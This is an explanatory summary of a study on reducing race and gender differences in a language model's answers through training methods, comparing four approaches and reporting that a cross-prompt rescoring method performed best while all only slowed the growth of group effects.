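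The reward model contributed to the difference in treatment, because it scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. The usual training method also compares answers only when they respond to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize the model for treating two groups differently.

Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and labelled the pairs that should get the same answer. They tried four training methods to make the model's answers more consistent. The simplest trained the model to give each next token the same probability under both prompts. This worked well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short phrases about the person's race or gender.

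The most successful method compares the quality of the answers instead of their wording. It rewrites the answers written for a man so that they refer to a woman, then scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. It does the same in the other direction, and penalizes the model if either pair of average scores differs. Because each comparison uses a single prompt, a reward model that gives higher scores under one prompt than the other can't create a difference.

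This method got the best ratings for consistency in longer answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But all four methods only slowed the growth of group effects. The model was most consistent before reinforcement learning, when it was also least helpful.

These results concern only group effects. Some tests used names to indicate race or gender, but none compared names within a group. A developer who wanted to reduce name-specific effects could apply the same method after replacing Emily with Sarah in the prompts.
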